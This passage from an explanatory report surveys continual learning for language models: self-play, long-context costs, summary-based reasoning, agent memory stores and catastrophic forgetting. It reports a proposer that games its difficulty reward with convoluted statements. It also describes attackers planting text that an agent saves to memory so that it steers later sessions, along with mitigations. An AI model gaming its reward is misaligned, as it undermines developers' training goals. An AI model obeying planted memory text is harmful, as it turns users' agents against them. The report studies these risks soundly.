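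*Test-Time Self-Play* shows how often the vote can be wrong. Yoshiyama and colleagues grouped Qwen3-8B's programs by what they did when run, and the largest group was correct for only 10 of the 28 targets. On those 10, choosing a program by vote worked slightly better than self-play. Voting did much worse when the correct group was the second largest, and failed when it was the third largest or smaller.

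These problems were deliberately hard, so votes on ordinary questions should be more reliable. But R-Zero's challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which only half of the attempts agree, and votes are presumably least reliable on those questions.

Running code avoids the problem, because the proposer's program defines the correct answer. For questions without such a program, researchers have suggested several substitutes:

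- *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) pools the answers of several solver variants and rewards the challenger for questions on which the variants disagree.
- *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.
- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* brings back a little human data.

Solvers and judges built from the same base model may share its misconceptions, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Human labels avoid this problem, but a system that relies on them still needs human data.

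### A proposer that exploits its reward

Even a perfect proof checker doesn't ensure that a problem is worth solving. Bailey and colleagues found that, over long runs, a proposer rewarded only for difficulty learned to write convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions made up of alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original statements, and these conclusions grew to almost ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of the new statements, which gave it more practice problems but didn't help it prove more of the targets.

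Their remedy is a *guide*, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each practice problem from 0 to 1 for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward. The difficulty reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, or zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Suppose the solver proves a convoluted statement in 2 of 8 attempts and the guide scores it 0.2. The proposer earns $0.75\times0.2=0.15$. If the solver proves a clear and relevant statement in half of its attempts and the guide scores it 0.9, the proposer earns $0.5\times0.9=0.45$.

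The guide kept the practice problems close to the originals in length and form, but it had a smaller effect on results. The fitted curves level off at 67.1% of targets proved with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Self-play without the guide kept most of its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, which proved about 60%.

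The guide also depends on human judgement. The researchers read the problems generated during a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. They expect a frozen guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because what makes a problem useful changes as the solver improves. A guide that keeps learning could adapt, but developers would then have another reward to protect from exploitation.

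### Learning from experience

The best-known argument for moving beyond human data comes from David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that a system that imitates people cannot go far beyond what people already know, and that developers have used up most of the best human data. Silver and Sutton think future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and the results. Rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as exam scores or a person's resting heart rate, instead of a human judge's opinion of an answer.

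The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Yoshiyama and colleagues cite the essay for the idea that self-play matters because its problems develop along with the learner and have no fixed end.

However, Silver and Sutton want more than self-play. They acknowledge that systems like AlphaZero never moved from simulations with one precise goal to open-ended real-world problems. Sutton later went further in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he and Javed, his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must constantly update its approximations from real experience.

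This objection to self-play is strong when the model also has to invent the world it practises in. If a model practises on an angry customer that it plays itself, the customer reacts as the model predicts, so the practice never exposes wrong predictions. The objection is much weaker in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean applies the same test to a practice proof as to a real one, regardless of what the model predicts. Programming is in between, because the computer really runs the code but the model decides what the code should do.

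### What a scaling curve would have to show

To count as a scaling regime, self-play would have to produce steady gains over several orders of magnitude of self-play compute, measured on problems that the model neither wrote nor trained on. Short runs should predict the results of longer ones, and self-play should beat reinforcement learning on human-written problems with the same compute. These results should also hold for models of different sizes.

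Bailey and colleagues come closest. They fitted the same kind of S-curve that Khatri and colleagues had used for ordinary reinforcement learning, and leaving out the last 30% of the run changed the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. But the fit covers only an 80-fold range, from 100,000 attempts to around 8 million. The curve also tracks proofs of the statements the model was training on, and the researchers tried only one model size.

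After 6.3 million attempts, their small model had proved more of the statements than a DeepSeek prover with 671 billion weights did with four attempts at each. The result is less surprising given that the small model made about 1,900 attempts per statement, counting its attempts at practice problems.

In Bailey and colleagues' results, the share of target statements proved through self-play levels off at about two thirds, although they write that in principle nothing limits how much self-play can learn. Some of the remaining statements may be impossible to prove, because software translated them into Lean and the researchers removed only the errors that another model detected. Better methods could raise the share proved, but on this evidence, more computing alone would leave about a third of the statements unproved.

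Absolute Zero provides the main evidence on how model size affects gains from self-play. It improved coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Self-play helped the stronger base models more, as Pachocki's view of pretraining would predict, but three models within a fivefold range are too few to establish how gains change with size. If the pattern continues in larger models, better self-play would make pretraining on human text more valuable.

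## Can a longer context serve as memory?

Self-play and other reinforcement learning improve a model by changing its weights. A model can also learn from the text in its context window without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. If a user pastes in a style guide and three corrected reports, the model will usually write the fourth report in the same style. When the session ends, the software drops the context, so the model starts the next session with nothing from the style guide or the reports unless someone pastes them in again or the software has saved notes.

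One apparent remedy is a session that never ends, with a context long enough to hold everything the model has seen. Whether this could work depends on the resources such a context requires and how well the model can use it.

### What the model stores for each token

A model uses earlier tokens through an operation called *attention*. In every layer, it computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value like the content filed under that label. For each new token, the model compares the query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far and takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

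$$\text{output}=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of each key. A token gets a larger weight when its key matches the query better, and the weights add up to 1.

A token attends only to itself and the text before it, so its key and value stay the same as the text grows, and the software can keep them in the KV cache. The size of the cache in bytes is

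$$2\times\text{layers}\times\text{KV heads}\times\text{head dimension}\times\text{bytes per value}\times\text{tokens}$$

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A KV head is one set of keys and values that a group of heads can share. The head dimension is $d$.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per value, the keys and values for each token take $2\times80\times8\times128\times2=327{,}680$ bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A context of a million tokens would take about 330 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights at the same precision.

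With full attention, the chips also have to read the whole cache for every token the model writes. Hardware that reads 8 terabytes a second would need about 41 milliseconds to read 330 GB, which limits the model to 24 tokens a second. Thousands of users can share one copy of the weights, but each user's conversation needs its own cache. Doubling the number of tokens in the text also roughly quadruples the comparisons needed to read it.

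### Six months of office work

Epoch AI estimates that an office worker takes in and produces roughly 100,000 tokens a day, about 30,000 from reading and 60,000 from six hours of thinking at the speed of speech. If the record also has to show what happened on the worker's screen, two screenshots a second at 250 tokens each add up to 1.8 million tokens an hour. For 130 working days of six hours, and a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions, this gives:

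| Record of the work | Tokens in six months | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 13 million | 4.3 TB |
| Screenshots | 1.4 billion | 460 TB |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That is enough for ten working days of text, or about 33 minutes of screenshots.

Epoch argues that much longer contexts could make continual learning possible, because a model could keep its experience of a job in context and learn from its earlier mistakes. It reported that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 2025 model Epoch used as its current example, already had a million-token window, and Fable 5.2's window is no larger, so at least some of the leading developers have stopped following that trend. Cost is one likely reason, since Epoch notes that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini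 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive.

Providers can reduce the cost by keeping a user's cache between requests. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 when the provider can reuse a cache. Input for an agent that takes 100 steps with a nearly full window would cost around $800 without reuse and around $28 with it. Caching makes long sessions affordable but doesn't lengthen the window.

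Epoch also expects long contexts to help reinforcement learning, since they leave room for longer attempts and for a verifier to reason about long answers. The drawback is that experiments take longer. If researchers need three weeks to see whether a new training method works, they can run only about 17 experiments in a row in a year.

### What the cheaper methods lose

*Sparse attention* lets each token attend to only part of the earlier text. In the simplest version, every layer limits attention to a fixed number of recent tokens, such as 4,096. The cache in the Llama example then never exceeds about 1.3 GB, but older text can affect the answer only through the tokens in between. Other versions search the whole text for the passages that seem most relevant. They require fewer comparisons but usually still have to store the full cache, and the model can't use passages that the search misses.

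*Linear attention* instead adds every key and value into one table of fixed size. With a head dimension of 128, a typical table has $128\times128=16{,}384$ numbers per head, which is as much as an ordinary cache stores for 64 tokens. A million tokens have to share this space, so they blur one another, and exact details such as an invoice number are the first to suffer. For this reason some developers use full attention in a minority of layers and linear attention in the rest. With full attention in one layer out of four, the million-token cache shrinks to about 82 GB. (Some newer designs have layers that update themselves while the model reads.)

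Another approach is to compress the cache. Using one byte per value instead of two cuts its size in half but makes every comparison slightly less precise. DeepSeek-V3 stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. The cache then takes about 70 KB per token instead of 330 KB. The model must learn this compression during training and loses any detail the list can't represent. Software can also delete entries that have received little attention so far, but a later question may depend on one of them, such as a clause in a long lease that nobody had asked about before.

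The method that takes the least computation is to have the model summarise old text and continue from the summary, which developers call *compaction*. A summary can be a hundredth the length of the original, but it leaves out whatever the model didn't predict it would need. Epoch acknowledges the objection that much of what people learn at work is hard to summarise. It replies that a model with a longer window could reorganise recent context while idle, or that training could produce a compact KV cache that holds more than a text summary. Both proposals are reasonable, but Epoch doesn't claim that anyone has shown them to work over months of experience.

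### Advertised and usable length

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them badly. One reason is that the attention formula gives a good match less weight as the number of other tokens grows. Suppose one earlier token matches the query well and all the others match equally badly, with a difference of 8 in the exponent. The good match gets 75% of the weight among 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% among a million. A model can learn to separate good matches from bad ones more sharply, but it needs training on long texts to do so.

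In the easiest long-context tests, a model must find one sentence in a long text, and the question uses nearly the same words as that sentence. NoLiMa, a 2025 test from researchers at LMU Munich and Adobe, removes this shared wording. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must answer which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window.

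Newer models are much better at finding information in a long context. In one version of the MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject, and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this version at a million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 18.5%.

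Office work often requires many facts at once, and the chance of missing at least one grows with the number needed. If a model finds each fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds all of twenty facts 36% of the time. At 99% per fact, it finds all twenty 82% of the time. A good score for finding one passage is therefore weak evidence that a model can reconcile a year of accounts.

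Long contexts can also make models perform worse. Epoch notes that in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, models sometimes went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. In long chats, earlier mistakes can also affect a model's replies so much that users prefer to start again.

### Reasoning through summaries

If a model works best with a short context, it could do long work in short stretches. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a small model to do this on mathematics problems. One round goes like this:

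1. The model reads the problem and its latest summary, if there is one, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It writes a new summary of one or two paragraphs, covering the methods it has tried and what it has concluded.
3. The software deletes the reasoning and starts the next round with only the problem and the new summary.

After 32 rounds, the model can have reasoned for 512,000 tokens with never many more than 16,000 in its context. Ignoring the summaries, attention makes about 1/32 as many comparisons as it would over a single chain of that length.

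The researchers started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights, and trained it with GRPO. They rewarded correct answers in each round separately, so no attempt had to be longer than 16,000 tokens. They also saved the summaries and used them as starting points later in training, so the model could practice late rounds without regenerating the earlier ones.

On the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a mathematics competition, the models scored:

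| Model and method | Reasoning budget (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one chain | 16,000 | 39.8% |
| Original model with ordinary reinforcement learning, one chain | 32,000 | 48.3% |
| Original model, revising its full previous answer | 192,000 | 50.0% |
| Original model, with summaries | 192,000 | 56.7% |
| Qwen's specialised reasoning model, one chain | 81,000 | 62.5% |
| Model trained to use summaries | 192,000 | 66.3% |

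With 512,000 tokens, the trained model reached nearly 70%. Summaries without any new training account for 17 points of the improvement at 192,000 tokens. They also worked better than giving the model its full previous answer. So deleting text can improve results as well as save money, presumably because old reasoning contains a lot of distracting detail. Results were best with summaries of two paragraphs or more, and got worse when the summary recorded little more than the answer.

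Wu and colleagues also tested the models on problems that the original model had failed in all 256 separate attempts. With 16 attempts of up to 256,000 tokens each, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them at least once, and the original model with summaries solved 20%. This suggests that a model building on its own earlier work can reach answers that repeated sampling rarely finds. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the researchers chose the problems for those failures, and the original model would probably have solved a few in another 256 attempts.

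A competition problem suits this approach because its full statement is short enough to include in every round. But an office worker's task may depend on an email from March that no summary mentions. The summaries are also used only for the current problem, so the model carries nothing over to the next one.

### One model, two harnesses

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the handling of context can matter. It consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline.

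GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of dropping the oldest messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing its model at its best, but an independent test soon found a similar effect.

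In September 2026 ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs, rounded here to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
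|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same weights. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it did far better on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens.

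ARC Prize cautions that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the context features its developer designed for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

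The choice of harness can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra scores 100% with a provider adapter.

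## Can notes and databases serve as memory?

Compaction can keep an agent working on one long task, but it doesn't carry information over to later tasks. To do that, the harness has to save information outside the context window and return the relevant part to the context when it's needed. These external memories already improve agents' results, most reliably when software can check whether the agent's work succeeded. Keeping the entries accurate is harder, and so is finding them when a new problem looks different from the old one.

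### One note from writing to deletion

Suppose a coding agent works on an online shop whose checkout test fails about one time in five. The agent gives the page more time to load, but the failures continue. It then finds that two tests run at the same moment and write to the same database, so each sometimes deletes the other's orders. Three weeks later a refund test starts reporting wrong totals for the same reason. Whether the earlier work helps depends on five steps:

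1. The agent writes a note. A useful one records that a longer loading time didn't help and that the tests shared a database. But a test that fails one time in five will pass its next run 80% of the time anyway, so a hasty agent could easily record the loading time as the cause.
2. The harness stores the note. If it files the note under one user's account, a colleague's agent won't find it.
3. When the refund test fails, the harness or the agent searches the store and has to find this note among thousands.
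4. The agent uses the note. It may ignore it, or apply it to a bug that has a different cause.
5. Someone revises or deletes the note when it stops being true. If a developer has since given each test its own database, the old note will send the agent in the wrong direction.

If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the note does its job 59% of the time.

Many systems search by *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts about similar things get similar lists. The software computes an embedding for the new task and returns the stored notes that are closest to it, often by cosine similarity:

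$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The search works well if the next bug is also about the checkout page. But a report of wrong refund totals has little in common with a note about checkout and loading times, so the search will probably return old notes about refunds instead. The two bugs share a cause, but the agent doesn't find it until it has nearly solved the second one. So it helps if the agent can search again once the evidence points to the database.

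### From document search to notes that agents write

Researchers at Meta introduced *retrieval-augmented generation* in 2020, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts. Their system searched Wikipedia for passages related to a question and added them to the model's input. Chatbots do much the same when they search the web. People wrote these documents, and the model only reads them.

MemGPT, which researchers at UC Berkeley described in 2023, could also write to an outside store. It treated the context window like a computer's working memory and the store like a disk, and the model called functions to move text between the two.

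By October 2026, services for agent memory were multiplying, according to LeMagIT's *Mémoire agentique* (2026). They differ in what they store and in who decides:

- Anthropic's memory tool lets a model create, read, update and delete files that last from one conversation to the next, as *LOCA-bench* (2026) describes it.
- The database company ClickHouse runs a small second agent beside the main conversation, which picks out facts worth keeping. ClickHouse's *Memory* gives the examples of a user who prefers lower-case database queries and a financial year that ends in March. Users can edit or delete each entry. ClickHouse says the feature isn't meant for reference material or for searching old chats.
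- Cloudflare's *Agents that remember* (2026) announced a service, in private beta that April, that extracts memories from a conversation, typically when the harness compacts the context. The model can also save a single item, and there are commands to list and forget entries.
- Databricks, a data company, offers a beta feature for preferences, facts and past decisions, according to Databricks' *Agent memory*. It keeps the raw record of each session in a separate store.

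The closest product to the example is ArcticMem, a memory system for the coding agent made by the data company Snowflake. It combines files that people wrote, such as coding standards, with lessons it extracts from finished sessions. Some memories go into the context automatically, and the agent can search for others. Snowflake's *ArcticMem* (2026) reports that the pass rate rose from 47% to 73% on seven internal tasks that the company chose, though two of them didn't improve. ArcticMem also learns only from successful sessions, so if an agent gave up on the checkout test, the next one would get no warning.

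### Lessons instead of transcripts

The simplest memory is a transcript of everything the agent did. It loses nothing, but it is long and full of detail that doesn't matter for the next task. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the agent store short lessons instead, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. After a task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. The agent then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. For each new task, the harness retrieves the most similar entries.

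They tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The figures are the percentage of tasks completed:

| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Past attempts in full | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines from past tasks | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Lessons from successes and failures | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

Full transcripts added about one percentage point, and lessons added between five and eight. The agents also needed fewer steps.

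The method uses the model's own judgement instead of human labels. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks and the model judges both successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. It will accept 32 real successes and 12 failures, so 27% of the attempts that supply "successful" strategies will have failed.

Ouyang and colleagues also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons, which added another two to three points. They describe experience gathered through memory as a new scaling dimension. Five attempts fall far short of the several orders of magnitude that a scaling regime requires, but the result suggests that test-time compute and memory can support each other.

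A model can also lose stored lessons when it updates its memory. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its whole memory after every task. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the model had cut the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored with no memory.

The ACE method avoids rewriting the whole memory. It stores memory as a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often the model marked it as helpful or harmful. One role attempts the task, another works out what went right or wrong, and a third turns those lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary software then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates, so one bad update can't erase the rest of the memory.

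On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, ACE raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 56.1% while the model worked through the test tasks in order. The score reached 59.5% when the memory started with lessons from a separate set of training tasks. The agent had no correct answers to learn from, but it got feedback on whether its code ran.

Without such a signal, the memory can make results worse. On FiNER, which asks a model to label items in financial reports, ACE without correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that misleading signals can pollute the memory. On a second financial test, ACE still helped without correct answers.

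ACE can put its whole list in the context, which avoids the search problem as long as the list fits. In one test, the provider could reuse the KV cache for 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input bill by 82.6%.

### Training a model to write the notes

In both of these systems, people designed the instructions for writing a memory. In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the memory. Their system, MemoPilot, has a *player*, whose weights never change, and a *writer*, which updates a text memory between games. The player meets the same opponent several times and can learn about that opponent only through the memory.

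The games were rock-paper-scissors, in matches of six rounds, and a two-player form of poker. The opponents were language models following written strategies, such as playing passively at first and then raising aggressively late in the hand. One training episode goes like this:

1. The player plays a game with no memory.
2. The writer reads the record of that game, together with the previous memory if there is one, and writes a new memory.
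3. The player uses the new memory in the next game.
4. The last two steps repeat, normally until the player has played three games.

GRPO then compares 16 episodes against the same opponent, game by game. Each memory's reward is the result of the next game alone. In poker, all 16 episodes use the same cards at the same point, so the luck of the deal mostly cancels out.

The memory has three tiers: an analysis of the last game, a list of beliefs about the opponent, and short instructions for the player. Each belief is marked as a hypothesis, verified or confirmed, with the evidence for it. The player sees only the instructions, so the beliefs don't distract it. After the next game, the writer gets all three tiers back so it can revise its beliefs.

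Cai and colleagues tested the system on new opponents, with at most 512 tokens of memory. The scores are averages over five games, in rounds won minus rounds lost for rock-paper-scissors and in chips for poker:

| What the player received | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| ReasoningBank's method, adapted to the games | 0.81 | −1.14 |
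| Notes from the untrained writer | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Notes from the trained writer | 3.28 | 2.03 |

Training mattered more than the format. In poker, a writer trained to keep free-form notes scored 1.04, about one chip less than a writer trained to use the three tiers. An untrained writer using the three tiers scored −0.23.

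Longer training episodes also helped. Cai and colleagues compared writers trained on two-turn and five-turn episodes by having each guide a player through ten games. The five-turn writer did better, and its lead widened as the games went on. In the paper's notation a turn is one game, so a two-turn episode seems to contain only one memory update, which would mean the two-turn writer never practised revising an earlier note.

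The notes also helped a much larger player, a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which scored 3.27 and 1.31. Most of the gain remained when another model rewrote the notes in more natural English. The writer had therefore learned to give useful advice, not just wording that suited one player.

It is less clear how far this would carry over to ordinary work. The researchers trained a separate writer for each game, and training needed a score after every game and many replays against the same opponent. They also extended the method to short sequences of database and programming tasks, where it raised the share solved within four attempts from 69.5% to 73.5% for database tasks and from 50.0% to 56.3% for programming tasks.

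Memories that become useful only after a long delay are also hard to reward. Rewarding each memory for all later games, instead of only the next one, lowered the poker score from 2.03 to 0.61, which Cai and colleagues attribute to random events in those later games. But a reward based only on the next game gives no credit for a note that becomes useful three weeks later, as in the checkout example. For now, hand-designed memories are easier to apply to work with such delays, while learned ones have done better where practice is easy.

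### What a past episode offers that weights do not

One could avoid notes by training the model on its experience. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to keep the original records even if such training works well. A model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually answer "Who did Plato teach?" later, but often fails on "Who taught Aristotle?". It answers both when the sentence is in its context. Training seems to tie the information to the kind of question the model practised, while a model can use text in its context more flexibly.

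The researchers tested this with small models trained from scratch. In one experiment, the training text defined thousands of secret codes and showed messages written in them. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The models could recite these definitions, and could use the symbols when the definition was in the context. Without the definition in the context, their success rate was close to zero. When the researchers retrieved a relevant training document and put it in the context, the models did very well.

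Agents moving through a maze had a similar problem. When asked to find objects they had often passed but had never had to go to, they did poorly. Retrieving past episodes helped, though performance was still far from perfect.

In all these experiments, the researchers ensured that at least one relevant record was retrieved, deliberately leaving out the problem of finding it, which is the hard part of the checkout example. The models also had to learn how to use retrieved text. When the training data had no documents that required using information from earlier in the same document, success fell to about 12% on reversed facts and 6% on the codes.

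Developers can instead add the reversed facts to the training data, but then they have to guess which questions will come up. Storing only lessons has the same problem, because whoever writes a lesson has to decide what will matter later. The full record of the checkout repair might mention a nightly backup that had nothing to do with that bug but explains a different one. Keeping both therefore seems sensible, with short lessons for everyday use and full records to search when the lessons don't help. Databricks' two stores follow this pattern. Ouyang and colleagues' results are evidence against putting full records into the context every time, but they aren't a reason to discard them.

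### Entries that go out of date

Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had stored them. An agent that only added entries scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. ReasoningBank also only adds entries. An agent that used the latest entry when entries conflicted also scored 0.21. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to correcting or discarding it.

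MemoPilot can revise its notes, but slowly. Its poker score fell from 2.03 against a constant opponent to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games. In rock-paper-scissors, a player with notes from five games against one opponent scored lower against the next opponent than a player with no notes (2.56 versus 3.28). In poker the old notes helped, perhaps because some of the advice applied to both opponents. If the writer revises its notes after every surprise, it will discard correct ones after one unlucky game, but if it waits for more evidence, it will keep wrong ones for longer. ACE's counters involve the same tradeoff, since an outdated item has to mislead the agent at least once before it is marked as harmful.

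### Skills that are hard to write down

An exact description of the opponent's strategy raised the rock-paper-scissors player's score only from 0.43 to 0.75, because the player couldn't turn it into good moves. The trained writer's notes were also plain text but worked far better, so part of the problem was that the description wasn't in a form the player could use.

Notes may not capture every skill. A programmer who has read thousands of error reports can often tell which line of a new one matters, without being able to explain how. A note can pass on a few of the clues, but probably not the whole skill. Reinforcement learning can build such a skill into a model's weights through practice, and a memory of a few hundred words can't easily replace that training.

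### Saved errors and hostile text

A wrong answer in a chat usually does harm only once, but if an agent saves it as a fact, it can affect every later task that retrieves it. The agent may also write new notes that rely on it. The model can also change a record while copying it. In Cai and colleagues' worked poker example, one entry cites the opponent's raise after the player called as evidence. After the next game, the entry says the player had checked, although the player hadn't checked in either of the last two games.

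Zhang and colleagues found that ACE still beat the model without memory when some of the lessons were wrong, and fell below it only when every update was deliberately harmful. Because the lessons are readable text, a person can also find and remove a bad one, which is much harder with weights. But deleting a conversation may leave behind the facts that the software extracted from it. Databricks' *Agent memory and sessions*, for example, explains that deleting a session does not delete the memories drawn from it.

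Attackers can exploit this persistence. An agent that reads web pages, emails or shared files may save text that an attacker wrote to influence it, and that text can then affect later sessions even if the attacker does nothing more. Recording where each entry came from makes the text easier to trace, and a harness can require approval before it saves anything from an untrusted source. The risk is greater when several agents share a store. Databricks distinguishes personal memories from an organisation's shared knowledge, such as business rules, which many people's agents may read. Restricting who can write to the shared part limits the damage, but agents then learn from one another more slowly.

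## Why do models forget when their weights are updated, and what reduces it?

Training a model's weights can teach it skills that notes can't easily convey, but it also tends to cause *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer, it still affects large language models. Methods from 2025 and 2026 greatly reduce it in short experiments, but a model that learned from its work every day would need them to keep working for years.

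### What happens to the weights

Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 1. It multiplies its first input by the first weight and its second input by the second, then adds the results. It has already learned that inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Now it has to learn that inputs of 1 and 1 should give 8, but they currently give 4.

Training reduces the error on the new example. Raising either weight has the same effect on the output, so each step changes both equally, and training stops at 5 and 3. The new example now gives 8, but the old one gives 5 instead of 3. Weights of 3 and 5 would have been right for both, but training didn't reach them because it calculated each step from the new example alone.

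Each weight in a language model contributes to predictions on many subjects, so training a model only on insurance contracts also changes weights it uses for arithmetic. Pretraining mostly avoids forgetting by mixing subjects in every batch, so that if one step harms arithmetic, the next arithmetic text pushes the weights back. Later training on a single subject lacks this correction.

### Two neighbouring problems

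Besides losing old abilities, a network can lose its ability to learn new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues showed this in 2024 by training image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy reached 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. This was partly because many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input. Regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values improved performance. Those networks were small and trained from scratch, so it's unclear how soon a large pretrained model would develop the same problem.

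A model also needs many examples of a fact before it can use the fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on the same statement repeated in two formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

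After repetition, a model could often state the fact but not use it, for instance to work out that a Zorvathine vessel can't hold liquid nitrogen. The share of answers that contained the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Varied examples cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. Eight times as much repetition did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

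### Replay, penalties and adapters

*Replay* mixes old material into the new training. In the two-weight example, training on both examples together gives weights of 3 and 5. Developers use replay widely because it works, but anyone who fine-tunes someone else's model usually lacks the original training data. The stock of old material also keeps growing. If half of every batch is old text, training takes twice as much compute, and each old document still comes up less and less often. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) add that a modern model has gone through several kinds of training, so the mixture has to protect the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge.

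A *penalty* needs no old data during the new training. It makes important weights harder to move. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. Training minimises

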